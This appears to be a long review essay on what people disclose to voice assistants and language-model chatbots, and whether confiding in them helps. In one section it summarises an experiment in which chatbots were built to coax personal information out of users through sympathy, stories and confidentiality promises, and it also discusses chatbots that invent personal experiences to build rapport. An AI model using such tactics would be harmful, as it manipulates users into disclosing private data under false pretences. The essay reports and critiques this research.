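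The studies also measured different things. Gratch and colleagues measured fear and the wish to look good, Laban and colleagues mainly counted words and analysed voices, and Croes and colleagues asked people how intimate they had been. All of these results could be true of the same person. Someone might be less nervous with a machine and say less to it, but still tell it something just as private, because a disclosure such as "I've started drinking on my own" takes only six words.

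The human listeners in the Glasgow experiments and the Ellie interviews were also researchers, whom participants had no particular reason to see again. The woman could instead confide in a friend, her husband or another relative, whose judgment could matter to her for years but who could also drive over and help with her mother. Experiments with strangers may therefore understate both the reasons to prefer a machine and the reasons to prefer a person.

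These studies offer only thin evidence, but the most likely pattern is that people give machines shorter answers about ordinary matters and find it easier to tell them about things they're ashamed of. None of the machines that spoke in these comparisons ran on a language model. An assistant that responds to what a person has just said may do better than a speaker that says "Okay, I see" to everything.

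### A scheduling assistant that never confided back

If disclosure depends on reciprocity, people should tell very little to a machine that reveals nothing about itself. In *Personally speaking*, Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026) studied what people told such a machine at the University of Minnesota. They published the study in February 2026 but recorded the conversations between February 2019 and May 2020, so their assistant resembles the older, command-based generation.

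The assistant, called Joanna, was a small circuit board and a Bluetooth speaker. In this Wizard of Oz study, a researcher in another room chose Joanna's phrases from a soundboard. Thirty-three young adults, 22 of them women, had 114 sessions with Joanna, up to four each over two days.

In some sessions, Joanna asked about each of the participant's plans for the day: when and where it would take place, whether the participant needed any reminders, and how stressful it would be on a scale from one to seven. In other sessions, it asked "How did it go?" about past events and had the participant rate how stressful they had been.

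Joanna said hello and goodbye, thanked people and asked once how they were. If they asked the same question back, it said it was doing well. It never joked, gave advice or opinions, or said anything else about itself.

Even so, 28 of the 33 participants disclosed something personal. The transcripts contained 256 possible disclosures, a little over two per session. Participants who disclosed anything did so between one and 37 times, with a median of 5.5. People who disclosed more often also said "I" more and used less positive language.

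Most of these disclosures were mild. When Joanna asked one person about work, they said, "It went well. I like my job." Another person revealed more when Joanna asked only about a snack they had planned to have after a test. They said the snack was "Bigger than I thought. Because I was angry about the test."

In a second phase, 37 other people rated 176 of the exchanges. About 55% of their topic labels were work or study, 14% were eating or sleeping and 11% were leisure. Feelings were the most common label for mental activity, at 34%, compared with 22% for plans. Only 30 of the exchanges scored above 3.1 for intimacy on a five-point scale. For 40 of the 176, fewer than about two-thirds of the raters saw even a possible disclosure. Still, each exchange led to about 20 different inferences about the speaker on average.

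More intimate disclosures tended to be more negative. The correlation was –0.33, so intimacy accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how negative the remarks were. Intimate remarks also strayed slightly further from what Joanna had just asked. Ferland and colleagues cite earlier work by Pickard, Roster and Yixing Chen as evidence that machines may draw more negative disclosures than human listeners. The Minnesota study can't test that because it didn't compare Joanna with a human listener.

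Ferland and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant's repeated questions about stress may have made the disclosures more negative overall, and they have removed those questions in their later work. The questions don't as easily explain why the intimate remarks were more negative than the others. But the same raters judged both intimacy and negativity, and people may regard bad news as more intimate than good news.

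The hidden operator may also have affected the results, because participants who suspected a person was involved might have talked as they would to a person. The eleven participants who said they had never suspected this averaged 9.5 disclosures, compared with 9.1 among all those who disclosed, though their median was lower, at 4. Ferland and colleagues also report that the average for these eleven was significantly above zero, but that test is easy to pass because nobody can make fewer than zero disclosures. A member of the research team was also sometimes in the room, which may have made people more guarded or more talkative.

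Ferland and colleagues conclude that people's disclosure to an assistant may not depend on whether it confides in them. Their results support this for small confidences over two days. They didn't test a version of Joanna that confided in return, so they can't say whether people would have told it more. Cox mentions several experiments in which people disclosed more to chatbots that disclosed things about themselves.

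### Speaking instead of typing

People spoke aloud to Ellie, NAO and Joanna, so those experiments can't separate the effect of talking to a machine from the effect of speaking aloud. The donated ChatGPT histories can't separate them either, because people chose when to speak rather than type.

In *Do We Reveal More or Less About Ourselves*, the fullest account of how speaking affects disclosure, marketing researchers Bonezzi, Melzner and Meyvis distinguish verbal from nonverbal disclosure. Verbal disclosure is what people choose to put into words, and speaking can raise or lower it. Nonverbal disclosure is what a speaker's voice and surroundings reveal unintentionally, and it is mostly absent from typing.

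Speaking could lead people to disclose more because it leaves less time for second thoughts. It could also lead them to disclose less, because a voice makes the exchange feel more like being with another person, and people care more about how they come across when they are with others.

In *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure*, Grau, Zierau and Blohm (2026) had 155 people report their health behaviour either by voice or by typing. Those who spoke gave less flattering reports of their good habits. The two groups should have had similar habits, so one of them was probably misreporting, and the researchers suspect that the typists exaggerated.

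The two groups did not differ significantly in how much undesirable behaviour they reported. A further analysis suggested that people felt less in control when speaking, and that feeling less in control was associated with admitting more. Without a significant overall difference, this is weak evidence that speaking leads people to admit more. The experiment was also about health habits, which people may discuss quite differently from a family quarrel.

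Across three studies, *Speaking in Private* found that people expect more privacy for information they speak than for information they type. This makes sense in everyday life, where most spoken words leave no record. With a connected device, though, the expectation could mislead people into saying things they would hesitate to type. Bonezzi and colleagues want consumers protected from mechanisms that misleadingly increase disclosure in this way.

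The case that speech reveals more is much stronger for nonverbal disclosure. If the woman says aloud that she is fine about her brother, instead of typing it, the recording may also contain a shaky voice, a cough and her husband's television. *How voice technology influences what we reveal about ourselves* (2022), a press release about the same research, lists emotions, health conditions, current activities, habits, ethnicity and personality among what companies could infer from such sounds. It also mentions industry patents for extracting this information.

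People's voices also change with the machine they talk to, which complicates these inferences. In the largest Glasgow experiment, participants spoke to the robot at an average pitch of about 268 hertz, compared with about 212 to the man and 211 to the speaker. Chiang and colleagues interpret the higher pitch as a response to the robot's childlike appearance. They also cite research showing that people often speak more loudly and slowly to Siri and Alexa. Software that treats a raised voice as a sign of anger could therefore misclassify someone who is only trying to be understood.

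### An Alexa that says "hm"

A listener's small noises, such as "hm" and "go on", encourage people to keep talking. In *Alexa as an Active Listener*, Cho, Motalebi and colleagues (2022) tested whether these noises have the same effect when a command-based smart speaker makes them. The researchers recruited 40 people at an American university and had Alexa ask each of them four questions, two about time management and weekly goals and two about personal choices and relationships. The researcher left the room while participants answered.

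Alexa made soft listening sounds at preset intervals of 7 to 50 seconds for half the participants and stayed silent for the other half. The program could not understand what participants said or even detect that they were speaking, so any sense that Alexa was following along came from the participants.

The sounds made Alexa seem a better listener, but ratings were low either way, averaging 3.9 out of 10 with the sounds and 2.6 for the silent version. People who heard the sounds did not talk for longer or use more words. They did use more negative emotional words, which made up 0.70% of what they said, compared with 0.40% in the silent group. That is roughly two extra words in a conversation of average length, about 670 words. This was the only one of four measures of disclosure that differed, so it could easily be a chance result.

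The paper's abstract reports more emotional disclosure and more positive words, but positive words did not differ significantly in the direct comparison. The claim about positive words is based on an indirect effect, in which the sounds made Alexa seem a better listener, and people who thought it a better listener used more positive words. But cheerful participants may have both used more positive words and judged Alexa more kindly. The same reservation applies to emotional support, where the effect was also only indirect.

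Participants who heard the sounds were also more irritated, rating their irritation at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 2.3 in the silent group. One found it jarring when Alexa said "okay" at the wrong moment. Yet several people in the silent group asked for this kind of cue. An assistant that timed its responses to what people said might please both groups, but Amazon's tools at the time were too slow for that.

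In interviews afterwards, some participants gave the reason that Gratch and colleagues had proposed for confiding in a machine. One said that Alexa felt more comfortable to talk to because it was anonymous and not a person. Another liked having no human around. Yet both had agreed to be recorded, and a separate device in the room was taping every word for the researchers to transcribe.

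## Why does asking for advice draw out more disclosure?

There are good reasons to expect people to disclose more when they ask for advice, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Such an experiment would take people with the same problem and randomly assign some to ask a voice assistant or typed chatbot for advice and others just to talk to it about the problem. Without that test, any link between advice and disclosure could exist because people with more to tell, such as those in the middle of a family quarrel, ask for more advice.

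### What the comparisons show

Research on voice assistants is the least helpful on this question. Völkel and colleagues compared several scenarios, but they counted what the imagined assistant did rather than what users revealed. The assistant made recommendations most often in the packing scenario, in 25.9% of conversations. In the experiments with real smart speakers, the device asked set questions and nobody sought its advice.

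The nearest thing to random assignment is a 28-day trial reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers gave some participants personal topics, gave others non-personal topics and let the rest choose. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the personal group, 9.6% in the group that chose freely and almost none in the non-personal group.

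The assigned subject therefore strongly affects whether the conversation becomes emotional. But the trial varied the subject, not whether people wanted advice. A better test would have everyone discuss a recent quarrel, with half asked to get advice on it and half asked only to describe it.

Records of ordinary use give little support to a simple link between asking for advice and disclosing more. In the donated ChatGPT histories, people revealed personal data about as often when ChatGPT was an advisor as when it was carrying out tasks. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests that real users typed to OpenAI's GPT models. These counts show that people share whatever information a task involves, but they give an address about the same weight as a confession, and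 someone who has a landlord's letter translated isn't confiding.

Psychologists also distinguish seeking advice from venting. According to research summarised in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), venting is open-ended and aims at emotional release and acknowledgment, while advice-seeking is more controlled and focuses on finding a solution. If that holds for assistants, people who want advice may give more facts about their situation, and people who vent may say more about how they feel. Asking for advice could then increase the breadth of disclosure without increasing its depth.

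### An invented quarrel between two sisters

In the following invented exchange, Helen has argued with her sister Ruth about their mother's care and asks a voice assistant that runs on a language model how to answer Ruth's text. The table lists what prompted each of Helen's replies and what she revealed.

| What prompted it | About Helen | About Ruth | About their mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; Helen opens by asking how to answer the text | She has quarrelled with her sister | She has sent an angry text | She needs care |
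| The assistant asks what the text said | Ruth thinks she visits only when it suits her | She stays with their mother at night, and her marriage is suffering | She can't be alone at night |
| The assistant asks what their mother needs help with | Nothing new | She once had to call the police | She has dementia and has twice wandered out of the house |
| The assistant asks whether Helen could do some of the nights | She works nights to pay off a debt | She doesn't know about the debt | She lent Helen £3,000 and hasn't got it back |
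| No question; the assistant says it would feel torn too | She is relieved that she can't do the nights, and ashamed of it | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Two days later, the assistant asks whether she sent the reply | She did, and she is afraid of losing her sister | She hasn't answered | She has had a fall |

The assistant never asks about money, Ruth's marriage or Helen's feelings. It asks what a sensible friend would ask, mostly about practical arrangements. Helen also reveals as much about Ruth and their mother as about herself.

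### Advice needs facts

The simplest explanation is that the assistant needs to know what Ruth's text said to suggest a good answer. Saffarizadeh, Boodraj and Alashoor describe a similar trade-off for users of Alexa and Siri, who get more value from the assistant the more they disclose, but hold back because they worry about privacy. If people disclose in exchange for something useful, they should tell more to a chatbot that helps them first.

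Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested this with typed chat in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to different chatbots and told them only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Some chatbots openly asked for personal information. Others were meant to answer the person's request first and then ask. A third kind also offered sympathy and stories about other people's experiences. A plain chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information.

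People disclosed about as much to the chatbots that helped first as to the ones that simply asked, and far more to either kind than to the plain chatbot. The researchers had predicted that people would disclose the most to the chatbots that helped first.

This null result is weaker than it looks, because 54.1% of the chatbots that were supposed only to ask for information also helped first, so the two groups had fairly similar conversations. People also disclosed mostly basic information, most often their age, hobbies and country, so the trial provides little evidence about how they disclose fears or quarrels.

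The trial also didn't test Helen's exact situation. A chatbot that recommends a book and then asks your age is asking for something in return, while Helen's assistant needs her answer to do what she asked. Participants rated the questions from both kinds of chatbot as less relevant and less justified than those from the plain one, and more often said they had given false or incomplete answers.

Zhan and colleagues compared some of these answers with the recruitment site's records and confirmed that 40 people had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to a chatbot that simply asked or one that was meant to help first. Only four had talked to the sympathetic kind, although it asked for personal data about as often. People seem to protect themselves from questions they see no reason for. Asking for advice may lead to more disclosure, and more truthful answers, because it gives people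 a reason for the questions.

### A practical reason to admit something shameful

Helen might never decide to tell anyone about her debt. But when the assistant asks whether she could do some of the nights, the debt is the reason she can't. She can mention it as a fact about her timetable, without having to ask for sympathy or forgiveness.

This is plausible, but no study of voice assistants or typed chatbots seems to have tested it. Researchers would need to compare how readily people admit the same embarrassing fact when the advice depends on it and when it doesn't.

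The closest evidence comes from *How Personification and Interactivity Influence Stress-Related Disclosures to Conversational Agents* (Sannon, Stoll and colleagues, 2018), in which 441 people described a recent stressful experience in a survey, to a plain chatbot or to a chatbot with a human-like persona. Those who used the chatbot with a persona described fewer problems in their home lives than the others did, but more money problems and long-running problems. They were also twice as likely to give very little detail.

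These participants could choose which experience to describe, so someone who didn't want to discuss her marriage could talk about her rent. Helen can't swap her quarrel for a less private problem, because the quarrel is what she needs help with. Wanting advice may therefore lead people to raise subjects they would avoid if an assistant just asked them to talk about something stressful. The 2018 study didn't test this, because getting advice wasn't part of the task.

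### Follow-up questions

People usually leave things out of their first request, and an assistant can ask for what is missing. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites Adam and colleagues' finding that people disclosed more when a chatbot asked for one piece of information at a time than when it asked for everything at once, as a survey does.

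Zhan and colleagues found a much larger gap when they compared their chatbots with a form that offered a more personalized chat in return for personal data. Only 24% of people shared any personal data through the form, while more than 90% did so with the chatbots designed to collect it. Only 6% answered every question on the form, compared with over 80% for the chatbots.

The form came before the conversation, so people had to decide what to share before they had seen what the chatbot could do, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that people are used to answering when someone asks them a question, but often leave boxes on forms blank.

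Questions can also bring back things people had forgotten. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that helped people reminisce with someone close to them. Participants said its follow-up questions led them to describe their memories in more detail, and one said it brought back "stuff that we might have forgotten". The median score for disclosing feelings rose from 1 in the first phase of the conversation to 2.5 in the fourth. The questions may not have caused this rise, since people probably take a while to discuss their feelings in any conversation about the past.

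To draw out more disclosure, the assistant has to ask for something. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, people didn't say any more when Alexa said "hm" and "go on". The question also has to suit what the person wants. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found that people liked follow-up questions that helped with their next step, but disliked them when they wanted a quick recommendation. If Helen only wanted two polite lines to send before work, a question about her mother's needs might have made her give up.

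### When the assistant confides first

Helen admits that she is relieved just after the assistant says it would feel torn too. Between two people, this would be ordinary reciprocity, but the assistant made up its disclosure. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people respond to such disclosures anyway.

The best evidence that people reciprocate a chatbot's disclosures comes from *Dialoging Resonance* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2021). The study randomly assigned 372 people to four versions of a text chatbot that made small talk about films and the COVID-19 pandemic, then recommended a film or a way to look after themselves. One version shared only facts, another added opinions, and a third added feelings. The fourth matched whichever of these the user shared. People disclosed at a deeper level when the chatbot consistently expressed feelings, and they were also more inclined to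 accept its recommendation. This is fairly close to an advice conversation, except that nobody had asked for the recommendation.

*Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (Shan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis with 94 participants, found no such benefit. Participants played a stressed student and rated how willing they would be to disclose various things to a text chatbot. The chatbot said nothing about itself, mentioned facts such as having seen many students feel overwhelmed, or claimed to have felt overwhelmed by exams too.

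Most of the differences could have been due to chance, but the chatbot that claimed to have feelings did make people less willing to disclose, possibly because it seemed fake. The thesis is weak evidence because participants had nothing real to disclose. It is also inconsistent about whether each person used one version or all three.

A made-up experience may work better when it resembles the user's own. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, studied typed conversations about career worries. Their chatbot asked questions until it had enough context, then took on the character of someone who had been through something similar. Among the 170 people in the analysis, those who talked to this character felt more rapport than those who talked to an ordinary chatbot. A third version, which could make only general remarks such as "I've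 felt that too", scored in between. Rapport might well make people more willing to confide, but the rapport scores don't show that they confided more.

The sympathetic chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' trial collected more personal information than the plain one, but less than the chatbots that simply asked for it. People saw it as less of a privacy risk than the chatbots that asked, and trusted it about as much as the plain one. The researchers call this approach the most effective, which is true only if honest answers and a lack of suspicion matter more than the amount of information collected. The chatbot combined sympathy, stories and promises of confidentiality, so any of these could have produced the result.

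All of these experiments used typed chat, so their results may not apply to speech. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which people who typed to a chatbot disclosed more than people who used its spoken modes. The researchers suggest that typing feels more private, especially in public places. In typed conversations, users and the chatbot disclosed about equally, while in spoken ones users disclosed less than the chatbot. The match in typed conversations could mean that people reciprocated the chatbot's disclosures, but it could just as easily mean that the model copied theirs.

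An engaging voice also led people to disclose more overall than a neutral one, although they used emotional words at least as often with the neutral voice. The Minnesota study of Joanna showed that an assistant doesn't need to confide in people for them to tell it something personal.

### Memory

When the assistant asks two days later whether Helen sent her reply, she can say what has happened since without explaining the quarrel again. Memory can also improve the advice. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study by Zaman and Hoque in which a chatbot built up context it could use for health advice, which particularly helped women in places with struggling health systems. But memory may also make people more guarded if it leaves them feeling judged.

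Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested the effect of a typed chatbot merely claiming to remember or forget. It introduced itself to 63 people as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation, and to 64 others as a companion that would remember it and get to know them. Each person had two short sessions about a day apart. In random order, the chatbot asked about loneliness and relationships in one session and about topics like music and cooking in the other.

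The two groups rated themselves as equally honest, at about 6.5 out of 7. People wrote slightly more to the stranger, about 84 words compared with 71, but the difference could be due to chance. When the questions about loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable with the stranger (about 5.9 out of 7) than with the companion (5.2). When those questions came second, there was no significant difference in comfort, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more.

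Helen's first conversation with the assistant is about a painful quarrel, so these results suggest she might feel more at ease if it said it would forget. But Cox and colleagues chose not to read what people wrote, so they can't say whether people told one chatbot more intimate things than the other.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of real memory and the closest to Helen's situation. In the study, 992 people typed to a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. The model received summaries of earlier conversations for one randomly chosen group, a profile based on a long survey filled in beforehand for another, and no information about participants for the third.

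People in all three groups reported deeper and more intimate conversations as the days went on, and neither memory nor the survey profile made a difference. Memory also didn't make people feel closer to the model or regret sharing more.

Akbulut and colleagues used software to count the disclosures in people's messages. The number rose over the five days in every group, but faster in the group with memory. That group averaged 3.34 disclosures, compared with 3.04 in the group without personalization, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The analysis was exploratory and the effect small. If the effect is real, memory leads people to share a little more without noticing. Everyone in the trial was there for advice, so the trial can't show whether advice itself drew out more disclosure.

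The evidence on memory in a spoken assistant comes from *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 24 university students talked to a voice agent called InteLLA for about five minutes a day over ten days. InteLLA ran on a language model and opened each session after the first by mentioning something from an earlier one. The students became more comfortable talking about personal matters and a wide range of topics, by about 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. Their sense of familiarity and their enjoyment did not reliably rise.

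Students who felt better remembered in one session tended to be more comfortable disclosing in the next. One student said that after InteLLA forgot their cat's name, they stopped trying to build a relationship with it and used it for speaking practice.

The study didn't test InteLLA without memory, so the students might have opened up just as much without it. The score for feeling remembered also included how well InteLLA seemed to understand the student, so it partly measured perceived responsiveness. The students were also having friendly chats, not looking for advice.

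Earlier disclosures may also change how the assistant replies. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, had a language model play users with various worries and generated 126 conversations for each pattern of disclosure and each model they tested. Models replied differently to messages of the same depth depending on what the user had disclosed earlier, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The differences grew with the total amount of deep disclosure and often lasted for several turns after the user returned to small talk.

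Because the users were simulated, the study can't show whether any of this leads people to disclose more. It does suggest that what Helen has said about her debt and shame could affect the assistant's answer when she later asks an ordinary question about who should do which nights. Kwok and colleagues also compared models with human supporters. On several measures, the two differed most consistently when the person seeking help drew back from a deep disclosure, as Helen does when she returns to practical arrangements.

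## Does confiding help when the listener cannot reciprocate?

Helen told her assistant that she was relieved she couldn't do the nights with her mother. Saying so might make her feel calmer, make her feel understood, or change how she sees the quarrel, for example by helping her realise that Ruth wrote her angry text after a night without sleep. People can get any one of these benefits without the others. Experiments suggest that people can feel calmer and better understood after confiding in what they believe is a machine, at least for the next few minutes. There is much less evidence that it changes how they see the problem, though that change probably matters most for getting over it.

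### Why venting can bring relief without recovery

Since the early 1990s, the Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé has studied what he calls the social sharing of emotion, people's habit of telling others about events that upset or moved them. He and his colleagues found that people talk about most emotional events, often on the same day. People expect talking about an event to help them get over it, and afterwards many say that it did. But people who had talked about an event generally reported feeling no less upset when they thought about it than those who hadn't.

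Rimé explains this by distinguishing two ways listeners can respond. A listener who sympathises makes the upset person feel less alone, but doesn't change what she thinks happened. If Helen believes that Ruth despises her, she will probably still believe it after an hour of sympathy, and Ruth's next text will hurt just as much. To recover, she has to interpret what happened differently, which psychologists call reappraisal. In 2012, Frédéric Nils and Rimé had people talk about a distressing film with a listener who either sympathised or helped them reinterpret it. Sympathy brought people closer to the listener, but reinterpretation reduced their distress more.

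A good listener usually needs to do both, in the right order. Someone who is still very upset may hear "Perhaps she was just tired" as taking Ruth's side. After acknowledging how much the text hurt, the listener can ask what else might explain it, or what Helen would say to a friend who had received it.

A command-based smart speaker can't offer sympathy or help someone reappraise a situation, while an assistant that runs on a language model can attempt both. People who dislike the sympathy may not stay for the reappraisal. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a 2026 feasibility study of a chatbot for stress, one participant wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Another said the chatbot's message felt kind, even though they knew it was automated.

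*Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of written support after verbal harassment, asked people whether they felt able to cope, which is closer to recovery than feeling heard is. Replies from language models averaged 5.45 on this measure, compared with 3.83 for human experts and 3.96 for other people. The models' replies also made people feel more heard (5.43, compared with 4.15 for the experts) and raised their sense of well-being. The differences are large, but people gave the ratings after reading the replies, and someone can feel ready to cope without having changed their mind about anything. The models' replies also scored highest on all three measures, so people may simply have liked them and rated them higher on everything.

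### Believing that the listener is a chatbot

Ho, Hancock and Miner's 2018 experiment tested whether people benefit less from confiding when they think the listener is a machine. They randomly assigned some participants to talk about how they felt about a worry and others to describe their schedule for the day. They also told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. In fact, everyone typed to a person, a setup known as the Wizard of Oz method. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that the researchers used this method because the chatbots of the time could not answer emotional disclosures well enough.

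People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, more understood and warmer towards their conversation partner afterwards than people who described their schedules. The benefits and the amount people disclosed were the same whether they believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person.

This suggests that people can benefit from confiding without believing that anyone cares. But according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, the study had only 98 participants, or about 25 in each of its four groups, so it could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of partner. Nobody wrote about their worry in private, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from having a listener and how much from putting the worry into words. The study also measured outcomes only at the end of the session, and Rimé's work suggests that someone who felt better then may have felt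 just as bad about the worry the next day.

Ho also cautioned that the experiment assumed a chatbot could reply as well as a person, which was false in 2018. This limitation matters less now because people often rate replies from language models above those from humans.

### Feeling heard until the label says AI

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated the quality of a reply from people's beliefs about who wrote it. Participants described a difficult situation they were dealing with and received a written reply from either a person or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on a language model. The researchers also varied which of the two they named as the source. Replies from the chatbot made people feel more heard than replies from humans. But USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, reports that people felt less heard when they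 learned that a message came from AI.

When the researchers labelled every reply truthfully, people felt equally heard by the chatbot and by the humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The chatbot's better replies seem to have offset the penalty of the AI label. This is the relevant comparison for Helen, who knows she is talking to a machine.

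Later experiments have mostly found the same penalty. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 people, who rated AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports that the penalty seemed to come from a perceived lack of shared feeling and concern. People were also willing to wait much longer for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once.

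Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied closeness instead of single replies. German university students chatted by text for 15 minutes with a partner whose answers had been written in advance by either people or an older Google model, according to The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections*. In emotionally engaging conversations, students felt closer to the AI than to the humans, but only when the researchers had told them the AI was human. Because the answers were prewritten, no partner could respond to what a student had just said. The closeness must therefore have come from what the partner seemed to reveal and what the students believed about the partner.

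Festor and colleagues found much less evidence of a penalty when they tested relationship advice. In their first experiment, 641 people read advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. They rated the quality of GPT-4's advice at 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for the human advice. They also thought its author was better at detecting the friend's feelings and more motivated to help, though no more likely to share those feelings. The labels on the advice made no significant difference to any of these ratings, and a second experiment with 500 people produced a similar overall pattern.

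A smaller penalty may still have existed. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 for quality with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label, a difference that did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. They had also picked the GPT-4 texts that sounded most human and dropped 288 people who misremembered their instructions, including the label. More importantly, the participants judged advice for somebody else, and someone whose own relationship is ending may care more about who is comforting them.

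People also tend to choose human comfort when they can. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father just after he had died. Participants then chose between two decks of cards, one with replies written by people and one with replies by ChatGPT. Across four studies with 691 people, they chose the human deck about 60% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher and said they felt more heard by them. The fourth study used situations from participants' own lives.

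Participants rated an AI reply only when they had chosen the AI deck, so people who liked AI supplied more of these ratings. In the first study, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and each had to write two replies to every one of 20 situations. A friend who knew the father might have given a better reply than those in either deck.

People can feel understood by a chatbot without thinking that it cares. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) doubted that chatbots could share their feelings or care about them, but felt understood when a chatbot remembered relevant details or recognised a feeling they hadn't mentioned. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, describe similar reactions among users of the companion app Replika. One wrote that she knew "in the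 back of my head" that it was an app, but that it genuinely made her happy.

### Less fear of judgment, and sometimes less distress

An AI label can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) studied people's mood after minor upsets. In the first of its six experiments, 600 people imagined working in a bookshop and arriving late because of traffic, then listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They typed an account of what had happened and heard a message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but the researchers told half that it came from a coworker and half that it came from an AI system.

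People who thought the message came from AI were less anxious afterwards than those who thought it came from a coworker (3.19 out of 5, compared with 3.73) and less stressed (2.97, compared with 3.39). They also worried less about what the listener thought of them, which appeared to explain part of the difference. A second experiment, with 1,099 people, found similar gaps when the human was a stranger from a support hotline, so the difference wasn't due to the coworker working in the same shop.

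These two experiments come closer to voice assistants than most of the research on labels, because participants heard the reply. But the message was a recording, and the upset was imaginary. Neither experiment included a group without support, so they can't show that either message calmed anyone down. They show only that people were less distressed after a message they attributed to AI than after one they attributed to a person.

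The advantage in mood disappeared in a third experiment, where 448 people typed about a bad encounter they had actually had and got one typed reply, either from another participant or from the older GPT-3.5. People were again less afraid of being judged by the AI, but their mood, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly from those of people who heard from a human. Raveendhran and Foulk had expected this, because the quality of the replies varied. They emphasise that less fear of judgment went along with less distress. If so, something else must have offset the benefit.

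Part of AI's appeal may come from low expectations. In the fourth experiment, people expected much less empathy from AI than from humans (2.77 out of 7, compared with 6.18). Everyone then typed to the same chatbot, and those who knew it was AI said it exceeded their expectations by more than those who thought it was a hotline worker. In a later experiment that compared a chatbot with real people, participants thought support from each was about equally effective. Raveendhran and Foulk note that people may come to expect more from AI as they use it, which could shrink the advantage.

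The AI label can therefore make the same person feel both less heard and less afraid of being judged. Which effect matters more probably depends on what the person has to say. Helen may want a person to understand why she is afraid of losing her sister, but prefer to tell a machine that she owes her mother money.

### Smart speakers for lonely older people

Much of the evidence that real voice assistants comfort people comes from small studies that gave command-based smart speakers to older adults. *Voice-Activated Virtual Home Assistant Use and Social Isolation and Loneliness* (Corbett, Wright and colleagues, 2021) reviewed seven studies, none of which had a control group. Two analysed customer reviews, and the other five gave people devices for three weeks to 18 months. Four of those five had only 7 to 12 older participants each, and the fifth had 30 participants of various ages.

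People in these studies often described the speaker as company. One woman said she knew Alexa was a machine but felt that "it's somebody here with me". Researchers in one study thought the speaker reduced loneliness in the moment without changing how lonely people felt overall. Another study, with 11 people, measured a fall in loneliness over at least a year. But its participants lived in the same neighbourhood, made video calls on the device several times a week and met one another at group interviews, any of which could have made them less lonely.

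In *Like another human being in the room*, Astell and Clayton (2024) followed five people aged 87 to 95 in British supported housing, who each had a Google Home speaker for eight weeks. The house manager chose the participants, and a technology company helped set up the project. Jack, who was 92 and had lost his wife after 76 years together, said at the start that he was lonely all the time. Afterwards he said the speaker kept him company and that losing it "would be like losing somebody in my flat".

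Jack used the speaker for the radio, music, games, alarms and help with crosswords. Jean, who was 87, liked asking it for jokes and said it gave her a sense of "a presence in the room". Neither described confiding in it. The study suggests that a voice in the room can ease loneliness, but it offers little evidence on whether people feel better after confiding in that voice.

The same is true of a larger study, *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024), in which 34 people who lived alone, with an average age of 77, used Alexa for at least half an hour a day over 12 weeks. Their average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a four-point scale, and their sense of having people to support them rose from 5.44 to 5.65 out of 7. The researchers gave them a daily timetable of greetings, music, riddles, jokes, meditation and calls to people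 they already knew. The calls alone could explain a good part of the improvement, and the study had no comparison group without a device.

Participants whose device had a screen improved more than those with only a speaker. But the researchers gave everyone in the same building the same kind of device, so the difference could have come from the buildings or the neighbours.

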